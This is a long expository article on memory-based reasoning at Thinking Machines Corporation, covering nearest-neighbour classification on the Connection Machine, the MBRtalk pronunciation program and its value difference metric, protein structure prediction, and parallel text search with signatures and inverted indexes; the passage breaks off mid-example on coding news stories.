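# Memory-Based Reasoning at Thinking Machines: David Waltz, Craig Stanfill and the Connection Machine

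## The research group and the idea of reasoning from stored examples

In memory-based reasoning, a computer decides a new case by searching a store of earlier cases with known answers, picking out the most similar ones, and using their answers. Nobody writes rules for which answer goes with which kind of case. Craig Stanfill and David Waltz proposed the method under this name in December 1986. They worked at Thinking Machines Corporation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company's parallel computer, the Connection Machine, had tens of thousands of small processors and could compare a new case with a whole database at once.

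Waltz's 1972 dissertation at MIT, on how a computer can recover a three-dimensional scene from a line drawing, opened the field of constraint propagation. Waltz then spent eleven years building up artificial intelligence research at the University of Illinois. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, asked Waltz to join Thinking Machines. Gabriel, Finin and Sun (2012), in *David L. Waltz, in Memoriam*, recall that Waltz was tempted by an atmosphere like that of MIT's AI laboratory in its early days. Waltz took a part-time tenured post at Brandeis University at the same time, and directed the company's Advanced Information Systems group until 1993.

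Stanfill co-wrote the founding paper and, with Brewster Kahle, a paper on searching text with the Connection Machine. The two papers ran back to back in the same issue of the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. Brij Masand and Stephen Smith, both research scientists at the company, worked with Waltz and Robert Creecy of the US Census Bureau to build PACE, a system for coding census returns. Gordon Linoff worked with Masand and Waltz on coding news stories. The papers on both projects are dated 1992 in Columbia University's list of Waltz's selected papers.

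Danny Hillis, whose MIT thesis described the Connection Machine, founded Thinking Machines in May 1983 with Minsky and Sheryl Handler, who ran the company. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of its later work. By 1990 the company led the market in parallel supercomputers, with sales of about $65 million, but it lost its subsidies and its technical lead and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, also reports Waltz's remark that many early customers did most of their computing on the machine's added arithmetic units and ignored its 64,000 simple processors. So the group presumably had a commercial as well as a scientific reason to look for work that suited the simple processors.

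### Episodes in place of rules

In the mid-1980s, most artificial intelligence researchers assumed that an expert's knowledge consists largely of rules. Expert systems, which make decisions using rules and word lists drawn up with human experts, were based on this assumption. In *Toward memory-based reasoning* (1986), Stanfill and Waltz proposed making the recall of specific episodes the foundation of an intelligent system, whereas others had treated it as an aid to another method of reasoning.

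If similar cases have mostly had similar answers, a program that copies the answer of the closest case will still act as though it were following a rule, although it contains none. In *Connectionist Models*, a 1987 paper mainly about neural networks, Waltz even called schemas (the general patterns in which many researchers stored knowledge) "epiphenomenal", a by-product of remembered episodes.

Waltz (1991), in *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's*, used Zipf's law to argue against simply writing more rules. If the kinds of case that a program meets are ranked from most to least common, then under Zipf's law the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the hundredth kind occurs a hundredth as often as the first. Waltz thought that the law fitted the words in a text, the pronunciations of English letters, diseases and mechanical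 failures, among many other things.

If 100,000 kinds of case follow the law exactly and each needs its own rule, the first 1,000 rules cover 62% of the cases that arrive. The next 1,000 raise the share only to 68%, and reaching 81% takes 10,000 rules in all. Real rules often cover several kinds of case, at least among the common ones. Waltz claimed that this stops being true in the long tail, where the number of rules needed may approach the number of phenomena.

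The argument works well against rules, but by itself it supports reasoning from memory less than it may seem to. Rare cases are a problem for a database too, because it can't help with them unless somebody has recorded an example. Waltz accepted this and asked for a database large enough to contain most of the phenomena ever seen, with the rare ones at roughly their true frequency. Records can still take less work to get than rules, since an expert and an engineer have to work out each new rule, whereas a record may already exist because someone needed it for another purpose.

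Memory-based reasoning also differs from programs that learn rules from examples. Such a program might turn a thousand medical records into a decision tree, a branching series of questions, and then consult only the tree. A memory-based program keeps the records and reasons from them only when a new case arrives. Creecy, Masand and colleagues (1992), in *Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering*, illustrate the benefit with Legionnaires' disease. The first patient would have matched nothing in a medical database, but once that patient's record was added, the program could immediately group the second patient with the first, without retraining or a new rule.

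Case-based reasoning is more closely related to memory-based reasoning. It also retrieves a past case, but it then adapts the old solution to the new problem, usually using a domain model (explicit knowledge of how the parts of the problem affect one another). Stanfill and Waltz said in 1986 that their method did not depend on a strong domain model.

Cunningham, Smyth and Veale (1994), in *On the Limitations of Memory Based Reasoning*, illustrate the model's purpose with Déjà Vu, a case-based system that designs control software for vehicles in a steel mill. One stored case moves a two-speed buggy, which runs fast, drops to its slower speed 200 millimetres before its destination, and stops. To adapt this case to a one-speed buggy, the program has to delete the fast run and the check that triggers the slowing down, but a list of matching and non-matching features does not specify these deletions.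 Retrieval can also go wrong. The software for a two-speed lifting platform has the same structure as the buggy software, but one case is labelled "raise" and the other "advance", so a comparison of surface features may miss the useful precedent.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a memory without a domain model would fail at complex planning and language tasks, though they granted that it did well at classification and retrieval. Their objection barely applies to the tasks for which the group built its systems. A pronunciation or an occupation code can be copied unchanged from an old case, and a document search only has to find existing documents. But the objection is a serious one for the 1986 proposal, which was about the foundation of intelligence in general. The distinction between the two schools also became less sharp over time. Waltz later described memory-based reasoning,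 in *David Waltz's Homepage*, as a branch of case-based reasoning.

### Finding the nearest neighbour

The matching step was much older than the group. Statisticians and engineers knew it as nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new case the answer of the most similar stored example. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the classic analysis in 1967. They proved that, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the method's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve.

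A garage's records of five cars that would not start can illustrate memory-based reasoning. The mechanic noted four things about each car and later found the fault. These five records are the training database, the stored examples whose correct answers are already known.

| Record | Lights | Sound | Weather | Fuel gauge | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dim | clicking | warm | full | starter |
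| 2 | dim | clicking | warm | low | battery |
| 3 | dim | silent | cold | low | battery |
| 4 | bright | cranking | cold | low | fuel |
| 5 | bright | cranking | warm | low | fuel |

A sixth car comes in with dim lights, a clicking sound, cold weather and a full tank. The simplest measure of similarity counts the entries that match. Record 1 matches the new car on three entries, records 2 and 3 on two each, record 4 on one and record 5 on none. Record 1 is the nearest neighbour, so the program's answer is a faulty starter.

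That answer depends on a single car, which may have been unusual. With k nearest neighbours, the program combines the k most similar records. For k = 3 these are records 1, 2 and 3. Adding up the scores for each fault gives the battery 2 + 2 = 4 and the starter 3, so the answer changes to the battery. A larger k reduces the effect of one unusual record, but may include records that have little to do with the new case.

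The count is flawed because it gives a full tank the same importance as a clicking sound. Much of what the group added was meant to correct this. Its programs used the database to weight each feature by how well it predicted the answer. For MBRtalk, the pronunciation program of 1986, Stanfill and Waltz devised the value difference metric, which treats two symbols as close when they predict similar answers.

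The group also distinguished fields from features. A field is a part of the record as supplied, such as a line of text on a form, while a feature is what the program compares, such as a word or pair of words from that line. The fields and features are the same in the garage example, but not in a database of free text, because two people seldom describe the same job in exactly the same words.

Creecy, Masand and colleagues describe memory-based reasoning as a series of variations on nearest-neighbour classification, with other statistical techniques added. They note that similar weighted measures had appeared in earlier literature, though few people had used them in practice. The novelty was more in applying such measures to words and symbols, on databases of a realistic size, and in claiming that such a simple procedure could replace an expert system.

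### The same match on the Connection Machine

An ordinary computer checks the garage's records one at a time. With N records and F features in the new case, it makes up to N × F comparisons, which is 20 for the garage and 400,000 for a database of 100,000 records.

The Connection Machine spread the records out instead. Its second model, the CM-2, had up to 65,536 processors, each with its own small memory and handling one bit at a time. A conventional computer, called the front end, issued the commands. Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) suggests thinking of the processors as an intelligent extension of the front end's memory, because they operate on the data where it is stored. In this data-parallel style, all the processors perform the same operation at the same time, each on its own piece of data.

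In the garage example, the front end puts one record in each of five processors and sets their scores to zero. It then broadcasts the first feature of the new case, "lights dim". All five processors compare it with their own records at once, and those with a match add one to their scores, making them 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. After "sound clicking" the scores are 2, 2, 1, 0, 0. "Weather cold" makes them 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, and "fuel gauge full" makes them 3, 2, 2, 1, 0. Finally, the global maximum operation compares the scores across all the processors and returns record 1. If features have weights, a matching processor adds the feature's weight instead of one, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

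The number of broadcasts depends on the number of features in the new case, so four features take four broadcasts whether the machine holds five records or 65,536. Finding the global maximum takes only a little longer on a bigger machine. If processors compare scores in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs until one is left, five scores need three rounds and 65,536 need sixteen. The total time therefore barely grows with the database, as long as each record has its own processor.

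When there are more records than processors, each processor must hold several records and go through them one at a time. With twice as many records as processors, each processor makes two comparisons per broadcast instead of one. PACE ran this way, with 16 examples per processor.

The machine still makes all N × F comparisons, so a buyer who wants the time to stay constant has to add processors in proportion to the number of records. There were also alternatives to brute force. Creecy, Masand and colleagues point out that text search on serial computers usually relies on an inverted index, a table listing the records in which each word occurs, so the computer examines only records that share a word with the query. The Connection Machine therefore suited the method very well but was not strictly necessary to it. It let the researchers try many measures of similarity on a full database and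 see the results quickly.

### Computing power in exchange for knowledge engineering

Waltz placed this work in a larger programme in "Massively Parallel AI", a 1990 conference paper that also appeared as a journal article in 1993. He wrote that machines on a par with humans would need at least ten thousand times more computing power and memory than any computer then available. Supercomputer designers widely expected all their machines to be massively parallel by 2000, but researchers in artificial intelligence, who mostly used workstations and personal computers, had given little thought to what they would do with such hardware. Waltz saw the nearest opportunity in combining very large databases with memory-based and case-based methods. He expected commercial systems of this kind to pay for themselves and to be steps towards truly intelligent ones.

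The 1991 report gives the clearest account of the programme's economics. Hardware was quickly getting cheaper, while software remained slow and expensive to write. Waltz therefore proposed using more memory and processor speed to reduce knowledge engineering, the work of extracting an expert's knowledge and coding it as rules. A memory-based system consists of a database and a fairly small "shell", which holds the similarity measures and the procedure for choosing a precedent. Programmers can largely reuse the shell, so moving to a new task mostly means changing the database and adjusting the measures.

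Waltz admitted that memory-based reasoning needs large, preferably parallel hardware and reaches decisions more slowly than a trained neural network would. It also works only where someone has already collected thousands of cases with correct answers, which can itself require expensive expert labour. The report gives this condition too little weight.

Neural networks, then called connectionist models, were the other candidate for massively parallel hardware. The subtitle of Waltz's 1987 paper, "Not Just a Notational Variant, Not a Panacea", fairly summarizes its position. Waltz liked that these networks could find a best match where logical systems require an exact one, and that they could learn and keep working when some parts failed. But the networks of the time were small or hand-built. They had trouble with variable binding, or recording who did what to whom in a particular instance,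 and it was hard to tell what a trained network had or had not learned. An associative memory, by contrast, can at least detect that nothing it has stored resembles the new case.

Waltz also doubted that a large network with random initial connections could ever learn all of language from experience. Large language models have since weakened the case for that doubt, though they learned from enormous quantities of text rather than the raw sight and sound Waltz had in mind. The paper's closing point has held up better. A computer can store a complete dictionary or a large text file word for word, which no infant can, so there may be little reason to make it learn language as an infant does.

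## Pronouncing English words: how similarity was measured and tested

Stanfill and Waltz first tried memory-based reasoning on English spelling, with a program called MBRtalk that worked out a printed word's phonemes (the separate speech sounds) and stress. English spelling is regular enough for known words to be a useful guide, but its exceptions make rules troublesome. "Gave", "brave" and almost every other word in "-ave" have a long "a", but "have" does not. Programmers usually wrote pronunciation rules by hand and collected the exceptions in a separate list. Daelemans and van den Bosch (2001) point out in *TreeTalk* that programmers had to repeat this work for each new language.

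Pronunciation was also a practical choice. Lehnert (1987), in *Case-Based Problem Solving with Knowledge Base of Learned Cases*, used it for a rival program because any dictionary supplies a large stock of solved cases. Researchers don't first have to decide how to describe a patient or a lawsuit to a computer, as they would in medicine or law.

### From a word to a set of records

MBRtalk's database had a record for each letter of each word. According to Daelemans and van den Bosch, a record held the letter, the four letters on either side of it, its phoneme and a stress marker. For the "c" in "fancy", the letters before are a blank, f, a and n, the letters after are y and three blanks, and the phoneme is /s/.

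Words often have more letters than sounds, which would leave some records without an answer. "Phone", for example, has five letters but only three phonemes. Researchers solve this by giving the spare letters a null symbol, so that "phone" becomes /f-on-/ and every letter has exactly one answer.

To pronounce a new word, the program fills in the nine letters around the word's first letter and leaves the phoneme and stress empty. It uses the Connection Machine's broadcast loop to find the most similar records and takes the missing entries from them. It repeats this for each remaining letter, then strings the phonemes together.

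### The value difference metric

The program's pronunciation depends on how it measures similarity. Suppose it has to pronounce the "c" in "fancy" and can choose between two records, one for the "c" in "uncap" and one for the "c" in "decide". In a simplified version that compares only the letters immediately before and after the "c", "uncap" matches "fancy" on the n, while "decide" matches on neither letter. A program that counts matches would copy the /k/ of "uncap" and pronounce the word as "fanky".

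As with the garage's records, the count weights every field equally, although the letter after the "c" is a far better guide to the sound than the letter before it. It also treats all mismatches as equally bad, although "y" and "i" usually affect a preceding "c" in the same way and "a" affects it differently. Stanfill and Waltz corrected both faults with the value difference metric, which uses only counts from the training database.

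The counts below are invented for an imaginary database in which every record is about the letter "c". They leave out neighbouring letters the example does not need.

| Neighbouring letter | Records | /k/ | /s/ | /sh/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n before the c | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| e before the c | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| y after the c | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| a after the c | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| i after the c | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

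The program first turns the counts into proportions. Write P(A|X) for the share of records with symbol X in a given field that have the answer A. When n comes before the "c", for instance, the share of /k/ is 36/60 = 0.6. The distance between two symbols X and Y in the same field is then

d(X, Y) = Σ [P(A|X) − P(A|Y)]²

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Between y and a the distance is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² + 0² = 2, the largest value possible. Between y and i it is 0² + (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, and between n and e it is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

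Next comes the weight of the field, which depends on the symbol X that the new case has there:

w(X) = √ Σ P(A|X)²

The weight is 1 if the symbol always goes with the same answer, and it falls as the answers become more evenly spread. Here y has a weight of 1, while n has a weight of √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72. The total distance between the new case and a stored record is the sum of w(X) × d(X, Y) over all the fields.

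For "uncap" this comes to 0.72 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. For "decide" it comes to 0.72 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.08, or about 0.09. "Decide" is now much closer than "uncap", although it has no matching letter, and the program correctly copies its /s/.

Wilson and Martinez (1997), in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, restate the distance between symbols in this form, but without the weight, and allow an exponent of either 1 or 2. They also note that the definition doesn't cover a symbol that never occurs in the training database, because its proportions would be 0 divided by 0. They set these proportions to 0, but mention that one could instead treat all the answers as equally likely.

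Rare symbols are a less obvious problem. A symbol that occurs in only one record has a proportion of 1 for that record's answer, so it receives the maximum weight of 1, the same as a symbol that has occurred with the same answer a thousand times. This matters little for letters of the alphabet, which are common enough, but it would matter in a field with thousands of possible values. Almost every value of a continuous quantity, such as a mass in grams, may be unique, and Wilson and Martinez consider the metric unsuitable for direct use on such quantities.

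### Irrelevant information, noise and smaller databases

In 1987 Stanfill ran MBRtalk with training sets of different sizes, with distracting information added to the records, and with noise in the data. The formula explains why such a program should tolerate a good deal of distraction and noise.

Suppose each record had a field for the day of the week on which its word entered the dictionary. Words entered on Mondays would have roughly the same mix of phonemes as words entered on Tuesdays, so the distance between any two days would be close to zero, and the field would add almost nothing to the total distance between records. A program that counted matches would treat every pair of records that shared a weekday as more similar.

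Noise does more harm. If random answers replace the true ones in 20% of the records, the differences between proportions shrink by about 20% for every pair of symbols, so y stays closer to i than to a. But the nearest record may have a random answer, and the only protection against this is to combine several neighbours.

No measure of similarity can make up for a missing record. Lehnert's program, PRO, gives some idea of how quickly a larger memory helps. It stored short sequences of letter groups with their sounds and chose a pronunciation through competition among the sequences. On 100 new words of four or five letters, it got 66% of the phonemes right after training on 250 words and 75% after training on 750. Random guessing among the candidate pronunciations would have got 55% right at that point.

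However, PRO's accuracy on words it had been trained on fell from 94.7% to 89.9% over the same period. PRO didn't store whole words, so each new word added more sequences that competed with the right ones. MBRtalk, with its nine-letter records, was less prone to this problem because a familiar word of ordinary length would normally match its own records at a distance of zero.

### The comparison with NETtalk

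MBRtalk's name resembles that of NETtalk, the neural network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained on the same task in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and produced the phoneme for the middle one. The standard version had a layer of 80 "hidden" units between input and output. After each training word, the learning procedure slightly adjusted the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. The standard version retained nothing of the words except these 18,629 adjustable strengths.

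For the main dictionary test, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a version with 120 hidden units on the 1,000 most common English words. It got 98% of the phonemes right on those words and 77% on the whole dictionary of 20,012 words. After five training passes through the dictionary, its score on the dictionary rose to 90%. Only the 77% is a fair measure of how the network handled new words, and even that includes the 1,000 training words. Without them, it would be about 76% if every word counts equally.

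Daelemans and van den Bosch report that Stanfill and Waltz got better accuracy than NETtalk on new words, using the same data. They also cite two later experiments, by Wolpert in 1990 and Weijters in 1991, in which simpler memory-based programs also beat NETtalk. Weijters used only field weights set by hand, with no value differences. The weights were largest for the letter being pronounced and fell with distance from it. The advantage over NETtalk therefore seems to have come mainly from keeping the examples, and less from the metric.

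MBRtalk and NETtalk are harder to compare because MBRtalk's window of nine letters holds more information than NETtalk's seven. NETtalk reached 97.5% on its training words with an eleven-letter window, against 95% with seven. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had kept the window small partly because they lacked computing power, and they were more interested in how a network codes information than in perfect pronunciation. They also estimated that the standard network needed only about 80,000 bits of storage, while the dictionary with its stress marks took nearly 2,000,000. A memory-based program does not get this saving of roughly 25 to 1.

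All these scores count phonemes, which makes the programs look better than they would sound. *Do Not Forget* (Van den Bosch and Daelemans, 1998) reports scores per letter and per word for a memory-based program trained on a much larger dictionary. The program got 93.6% of letters right, including the stress, but only 64.6% of whole words. At 77% per letter, a seven-letter word would be entirely right only about one time in six if the errors were independent.

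### Revisions and theory

In 1993 Scott Cost and Steven Salzberg revised the metric for their program PEBLS, which they tried on pronunciation, protein structure and DNA. In the original metric, the weight depends on the symbol in the new case, so swapping the new case and the stored record can change the distance. In the invented example, a new y is 0.08 from a stored i, but a new i is 0.07 from a stored y. Cost and Salzberg made the distance the same in both directions. They also weighted the stored records so that those that had predicted their neighbours' answers poorly counted for less.

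*Towards a Better Understanding of Memory-Based Reasoning Systems* (Rachlin, Kasif and colleagues, 1994) examined whether a program that measures similarity using proportions still needs its records once it has the counts. It compared PEBLS with a popular Bayesian classifier, which keeps only the counts and combines the evidence from each field as though the fields were independent once the answer is known. PEBLS did comparatively well on a wide range of real and artificial data. The paper also proves that, given unlimited examples, PEBLS attains perfect accuracy whenever the Bayesian classifier does, and can learn some natural kinds of concept that the classifier cannot.

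A staircase lamp with two switches shows how this can happen. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Suppose each switch is up 70% of the time, independently of the other. When both are down, the lamp is dark, but the Bayesian classifier rates "lit" about 7.5 times as likely as "dark". When one switch is down, the lamp is usually lit, because the other switch is usually up, and the classifier combines this evidence from both switches. PEBLS would find a stored record with both switches down, at a distance of zero, and copy its answer, "dark".

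The same lamp also shows a weakness of the metric. Value differences are computed one field at a time, so they miss information that exists only in a combination of fields. If each switch is up exactly half the time, "up" and "down" predict the same mixture of lit and dark, and the distance between them is zero. All the records are then equally near, so PEBLS can't use distance to choose among them either. Counting matches would solve this problem, although it fails on "fancy".

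In 1998, Waltz and several colleagues described memory-based reasoning more generally, in terms of probability. They divided it into defining which stored cases are relevant to a query, retrieving those cases, and applying a local learning procedure to them. The simplest such procedure is to copy the answer from the nearest case. A program could also retrieve a few hundred similar cases and fit a statistical model to those alone, which makes the distinction between memory and statistics much less sharp than it seemed in 1986.

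### Whether a program can forget the exceptions

If stored episodes can do more than rules, unusual episodes should be worth keeping. Many learning methods instead discard exceptions as likely noise. Van den Bosch and Daelemans tested whether keeping exceptions helps, using 77,565 English words, which gave 675,745 letter records. They trained on nine-tenths of the records and tested on the rest.

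Their program compared letters by simple matching and copied the single nearest record, but it weighted each field by its information gain, the number of bits by which knowing the field's value reduces uncertainty about the answer. If /k/ and /s/ are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, so a field's gain can range from zero, if it leaves the odds unchanged, to one bit, if it settles the answer.

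Merging identical records lost no information. Hundreds of words end in "ing", pronounced the same way, for example, and one record with a frequency count can replace all the copies. Merging left 222,601 distinct records and cut storage by about 63%, not counting the space for the frequencies.

Van den Bosch and Daelemans then deleted 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the distinct records and retested the program each time. As a baseline, they deleted records at random. Deleting 10% at random made performance 20.7% worse, which presumably means that the error rate rose from 6.4% to about 7.7%.

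Deleting the least typical records hurt performance more than deleting records at random. The least typical records were often fragments of words with foreign spellings, such as "Czech" and "bureaucrat". Deleting the most typical records, or those whose nearest neighbours had different answers, was also worse than random deletion. These results suggest that both regular and irregular examples were useful.

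The only records the program could lose without harm were those that had predicted their neighbours' answers worst, up to about 5% of the total. Most of these could never have determined an answer. With a seven-letter window, for example, the first letters of "algorithm" and "algorithmic" look identical but differ in stress. In such cases the program always chose the more frequent answer, so the records with the other answer were useless. There were 9,443 such records, or 4.2% of the total.

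The experiment supports Waltz's view that a long tail of rare cases matters, at least for English spelling. The result may depend partly on copying a single neighbour. Van den Bosch and Daelemans themselves suggest that deletions might do less damage if the program consulted several.

The same researchers had also built a compressed memory called IGTree, in which some entries resemble rules and others resemble episodes. For each letter, it stores only enough context to make the pronunciation unique in the dictionary. A "v" followed by "o" is always /v/, which amounts to a general rule. Distinguishing the "i" in "president" from the "i" in "preside" requires the "es" before it and the "den" after it, which is close to storing the word. IGTree is fast on an ordinary computer, but Daelemans and van den Bosch found that this sort of abstraction reduces accuracy on new words.

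### From letters to amino acids

Thinking Machines also applied the method to predicting protein structure, a problem with much the same form as pronunciation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each stretch of the chain folds into a local shape, such as a helix or a strand, called its secondary structure. The amino acids take the place of letters, and the secondary structure takes the place of the phoneme. Zhang, Waltz and Mesirov (1988), in *Protein Structure Prediction by Memory-base Reasoning*, used 112 proteins of known structure as the database.

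By 1992 the group no longer relied on memory-based reasoning alone. *A hybrid algorithm for determining protein structure* (Zhang, 1994) describes a system in which a neural network, a statistical module and a memory-based reasoner each made a prediction, and a second neural network learned to combine them. The system predicted secondary structure with 66.4% accuracy.

The combiner did slightly better than a majority vote, since at least two of the three modules were right for 64% of the amino acids. At least one module was right for 77%, so the three methods made partly different mistakes and a better combiner could have gained more. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the memory-based module added, though the group evidently no longer expected it to be enough by itself.

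Later neural networks and support vector machines (another kind of trained classifier) passed 76%, according to *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to protein secondary structure prediction* (2008). An important part of that improvement came from adding an alignment profile to the input for each protein. The profile summarizes how the protein's sequence varies among related proteins.

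## Searching text and coding news stories

MBRtalk could compare its records position by position because they all had the same nine letter positions, but newspaper articles have no such fields. Two articles about the same merger may differ in length, order and most of their wording, and a simple program can do little more than count the words they share. Stanfill worked on this problem with Brewster Kahle while also working on pronunciation. Their search system found the stored documents most similar to a query, which is the first step of memory-based reasoning. Six years later the group added the second step, copying the answers attached to those documents.

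### Documents as patterns of bits

Commercial search services of the time mostly used Boolean queries, which join words with "and", "or" and "not". A query for a single word misses every relevant document that uses a different word. In their patent on the system, *Method for searching a database system including parallel processors*, Kahle and Stanfill adopted an older alternative, in which the user assigns points to each query word and the program lists first the documents whose words earn the most points in total.

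Each processor needs a compact version of its documents so that the machine can score every document at once. The program discards trivial words such as "the" and usually keeps only noun phrases, which cuts the text to about a third of its original size. It then puts each remaining word through ten hash functions, fixed calculations that turn a word into an apparently random number. The ten numbers are positions in a table of 512 bits, all initially zero, and the program sets the bits at those positions to one. Stanfill later called the finished table a signature. A document with ninety indexed words needs three signatures of thirty words each, normally stored in three different processors.

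To look for a word, a processor checks the word's ten bits. If any is zero, the word is definitely absent. If all ten are one, the word is probably present, but other words may have set those bits. A smaller example, with a ten-bit signature and two bits per word, shows the problem. Suppose a document contains only "merger", which sets bits 2 and 7, and "bank", which sets bits 4 and 9.

| Query word | Its positions | Bits found there | Program's answer | Truth |
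|---|---|---|---|---|
| merger | 2, 7 | 1, 1 | present | present |
| tennis | 2, 5 | 1, 0 | absent | absent |
| volcano | 4, 7 | 1, 1 | present | absent |

"Volcano" is a false hit, because "bank" set one of its bits and "merger" set the other. If a signature has b bits and holds w words, with ten positions per word, the chance of a false hit is roughly

P(false hit) = [1 − (1 − 1/b)^(10w)]^10

The inner power is the chance that a given bit is still zero after all the words have been added. With 15 words in 512 bits, about a quarter of the bits are one, and the chance that ten random bits are all one is about one in a million. With 30 words, 44% of the bits are one and the chance rises to about 3 in 10,000.

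In *Parallel Information Retrieval Algorithms*, Stanfill used larger signatures of 4,096 bits, with 120 words each. They took up 30% as much space as the text and gave less than one false hit per gigabyte for each query word. Putting 320 words in each signature would have reduced the space to 14% but produced about 615 false hits per gigabyte. A few false hits matter little in a long query, since each adds only one word's points to a document's total.

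### Scoring and relevance feedback

Scoring uses the same broadcast loop as the garage example. If "merger" is worth 5 points, every processor that has all ten of the word's bits set to 1 adds 5 to its score. At the end, the machine combines the scores of signatures that belong to the same document.

Kahle and Stanfill's patent includes a way to find the highest score without comparing processors in pairs. For example, three documents might have scores of 6, 5 and 3, or 110, 101 and 011 in binary. All the processors check their leftmost digit at once. Since at least one has a 1 there, the document with 011 drops out because it has a 0. The document with 101 drops out at the middle digit, which leaves 110. The number of steps depends on how many binary digits the scores have, not on the number of documents. The front end then removes the highest-scoring document and repeats the process to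 find the second-best.

The user reads the best documents and marks them as good or bad. The program builds a new query from the marked documents, giving a word more points if, for example, it appears in several good ones or in a headline. The new query produced by this method, called relevance feedback, may contain hundreds of words. Each word is weak evidence of what the user wants, but only a closely related document is likely to share a large proportion of them.

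Gerard Salton, a leading researcher in text retrieval, had described relevance feedback in 1971. Kahle and Stanfill argued for the Connection Machine on the grounds that the long queries used in relevance feedback required an exhaustive search, which they considered impractical on the serial mainframes then in use. In their 1986 article, *Parallel free-text search on the connection machine system*, they also presented exhaustive search of large databases as newly feasible.

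Dow Jones, the business news company, sold this kind of search to its subscribers as DowQuest. According to WatersTechnology's *DowQuest Brings Parallel Processing To Retrieval*, a trade report on its launch, the service covered 185 publications and answered in about 74 milliseconds on a Connection Machine with 32,000 processors. A second machine served as a backup.

DowQuest's results could be hard to understand, despite its speed. Erickson and Salomon (1991), in *Designing a Desktop Information System*, watched people use it and found that many gave up before trying feedback when the first list contained irrelevant articles. Others asked for more articles like the one they had chosen, saw that same article at the top of the new list, and concluded that the database held nothing else of interest. Any nearest-neighbour program ranks the chosen article first, because a document's closest match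 is itself.

Feedback could also pull a search off topic. Erickson and Salomon asked why Apple's share price had fallen, and after a couple of rounds they were getting articles about technology shares in general. Articles about Apple's shares usually discussed the wider market too, so each round of feedback gave more weight to terms about the market.

### The case for an ordinary computer

An ordinary computer can use an inverted index to skip documents that share no words with the query. In *Parallel Querying of Large Databases*, Stone (1987) used a simple model of the machines to argue that a serial computer with an index would often beat 64,000 processors reading the whole database. Reading the data from disk took most of the time, and adding processors did little to speed up that step.

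In a rough calculation, if a million documents each have one 4,096-bit signature, an exhaustive search has to read 512 megabytes. If ten query words each occur in 2,000 documents, and each index entry takes four bytes, an index search reads only 80 kilobytes.

A signature search avoids the problem if all the signatures are already in memory, but the processors described in the patent had only 4,096 bits of memory each. With six tables of thirty words per processor, a full machine of 65,536 processors could hold about 12 million indexed words. Stanfill later estimated that a full CM-2 would need 1.3 seconds to search and rank 100 gigabytes of text using signatures in memory, but 150 seconds to read those signatures from disk. Running a hundred queries in one batch would spread the reading time across them, but Stanfill acknowledged that this had not proved attractive in practice.

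Salton and Chris Buckley joined the criticism in 1988. In *Parallel text search methods*, they compared the new parallel methods with serial alternatives and found no large-scale gain in retrieval quality or efficiency. They also pointed out that signatures do not support general weighting of words within documents. A signature records only whether a word is present, so an article that mentions a merger in passing gets the same points for "merger" as one entirely about a merger.

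Stanfill accepted the objections about disks and weighting, but noted that signatures were easy to update, worked well with tape, and needed only simple hardware. These are advantages for a database that changes often and fits in memory, but they are much more modest than the original claim.

### The group's own inverted index

By 1989 the group had its own index-based method. *A Parallel Indexed Algorithm For Information Retrieval* (Stanfill, Thau and Waltz, 1989) describes a program that could search databases on disk as well as in memory and could weight words within documents. The index entries for each word are spread across the processors. When the word appears in a query, each processor takes one entry, multiplies the word's weight in the query by its weight in the document, and sends the result to the processor that keeps the document's score.

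On the CM-2, sending one of these messages took about 70 times as long as an addition within a processor. But the program handles only the entries for the query words, so the method's advantage increases as the database grows. Stanfill calculated the following times for a ten-word query on a full CM-2 with everything in memory. The inverted-index figures are for the simpler version without document weights, but adding the weights takes only slightly longer.

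| Text in database | Signatures | Parallel inverted index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 37 ms | 50 ms |
| 10 gigabytes | 149 ms | 75 ms |
| 100 gigabytes | 1,268 ms | 334 ms |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 12,451 ms | 2,918 ms |

Disks were still a problem. Finding one query word's entries on the disk array took about 200 milliseconds, while scoring them took 1 to 9 milliseconds in a more refined version of the index. Stanfill expected independent access to each disk to help, but that was still in development.

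The critics were largely right about exhaustive search. Relevance feedback did not depend on it, and the group's best method for large databases used the kind of index that the original system was meant to replace. The critics were less clearly right about parallel computing, since Stone had also proposed a parallel method based on inverted files, and most later parallel search systems followed that approach.

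In *An Information Retrieval Test-bed on the CM-5*, Masand and Stanfill eventually described inverted files as the only technique that had proved capable of interactive access to very large databases. Their test machine could index 2.2 gigabytes of text in 20 minutes using 64 conventional microprocessors with 32 megabytes of memory each, so text search did not need tens of thousands of one-bit processors.

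### Copying the codes of similar stories

Dow Jones editors assigned codes for industry, subject and so on to each press release on the company's news wire. Masand, Linoff and Waltz used these coded stories as a training database in 1992. Their program submits a new story as a query to SEEKER, a text search system with relevance feedback. SEEKER returns the most similar stored stories, and the program treats their codes as votes for the new story's codes.

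To see how such a vote can work, suppose the new story is about an airline ordering jet engines and the search returns four neighbours.

| Neighbour | Similarity score | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | airlines, aerospace |
| 2 | 80 | aerospace, contracts |
| 3 | 70 | airlines |
| 4 | 60 | earnings |

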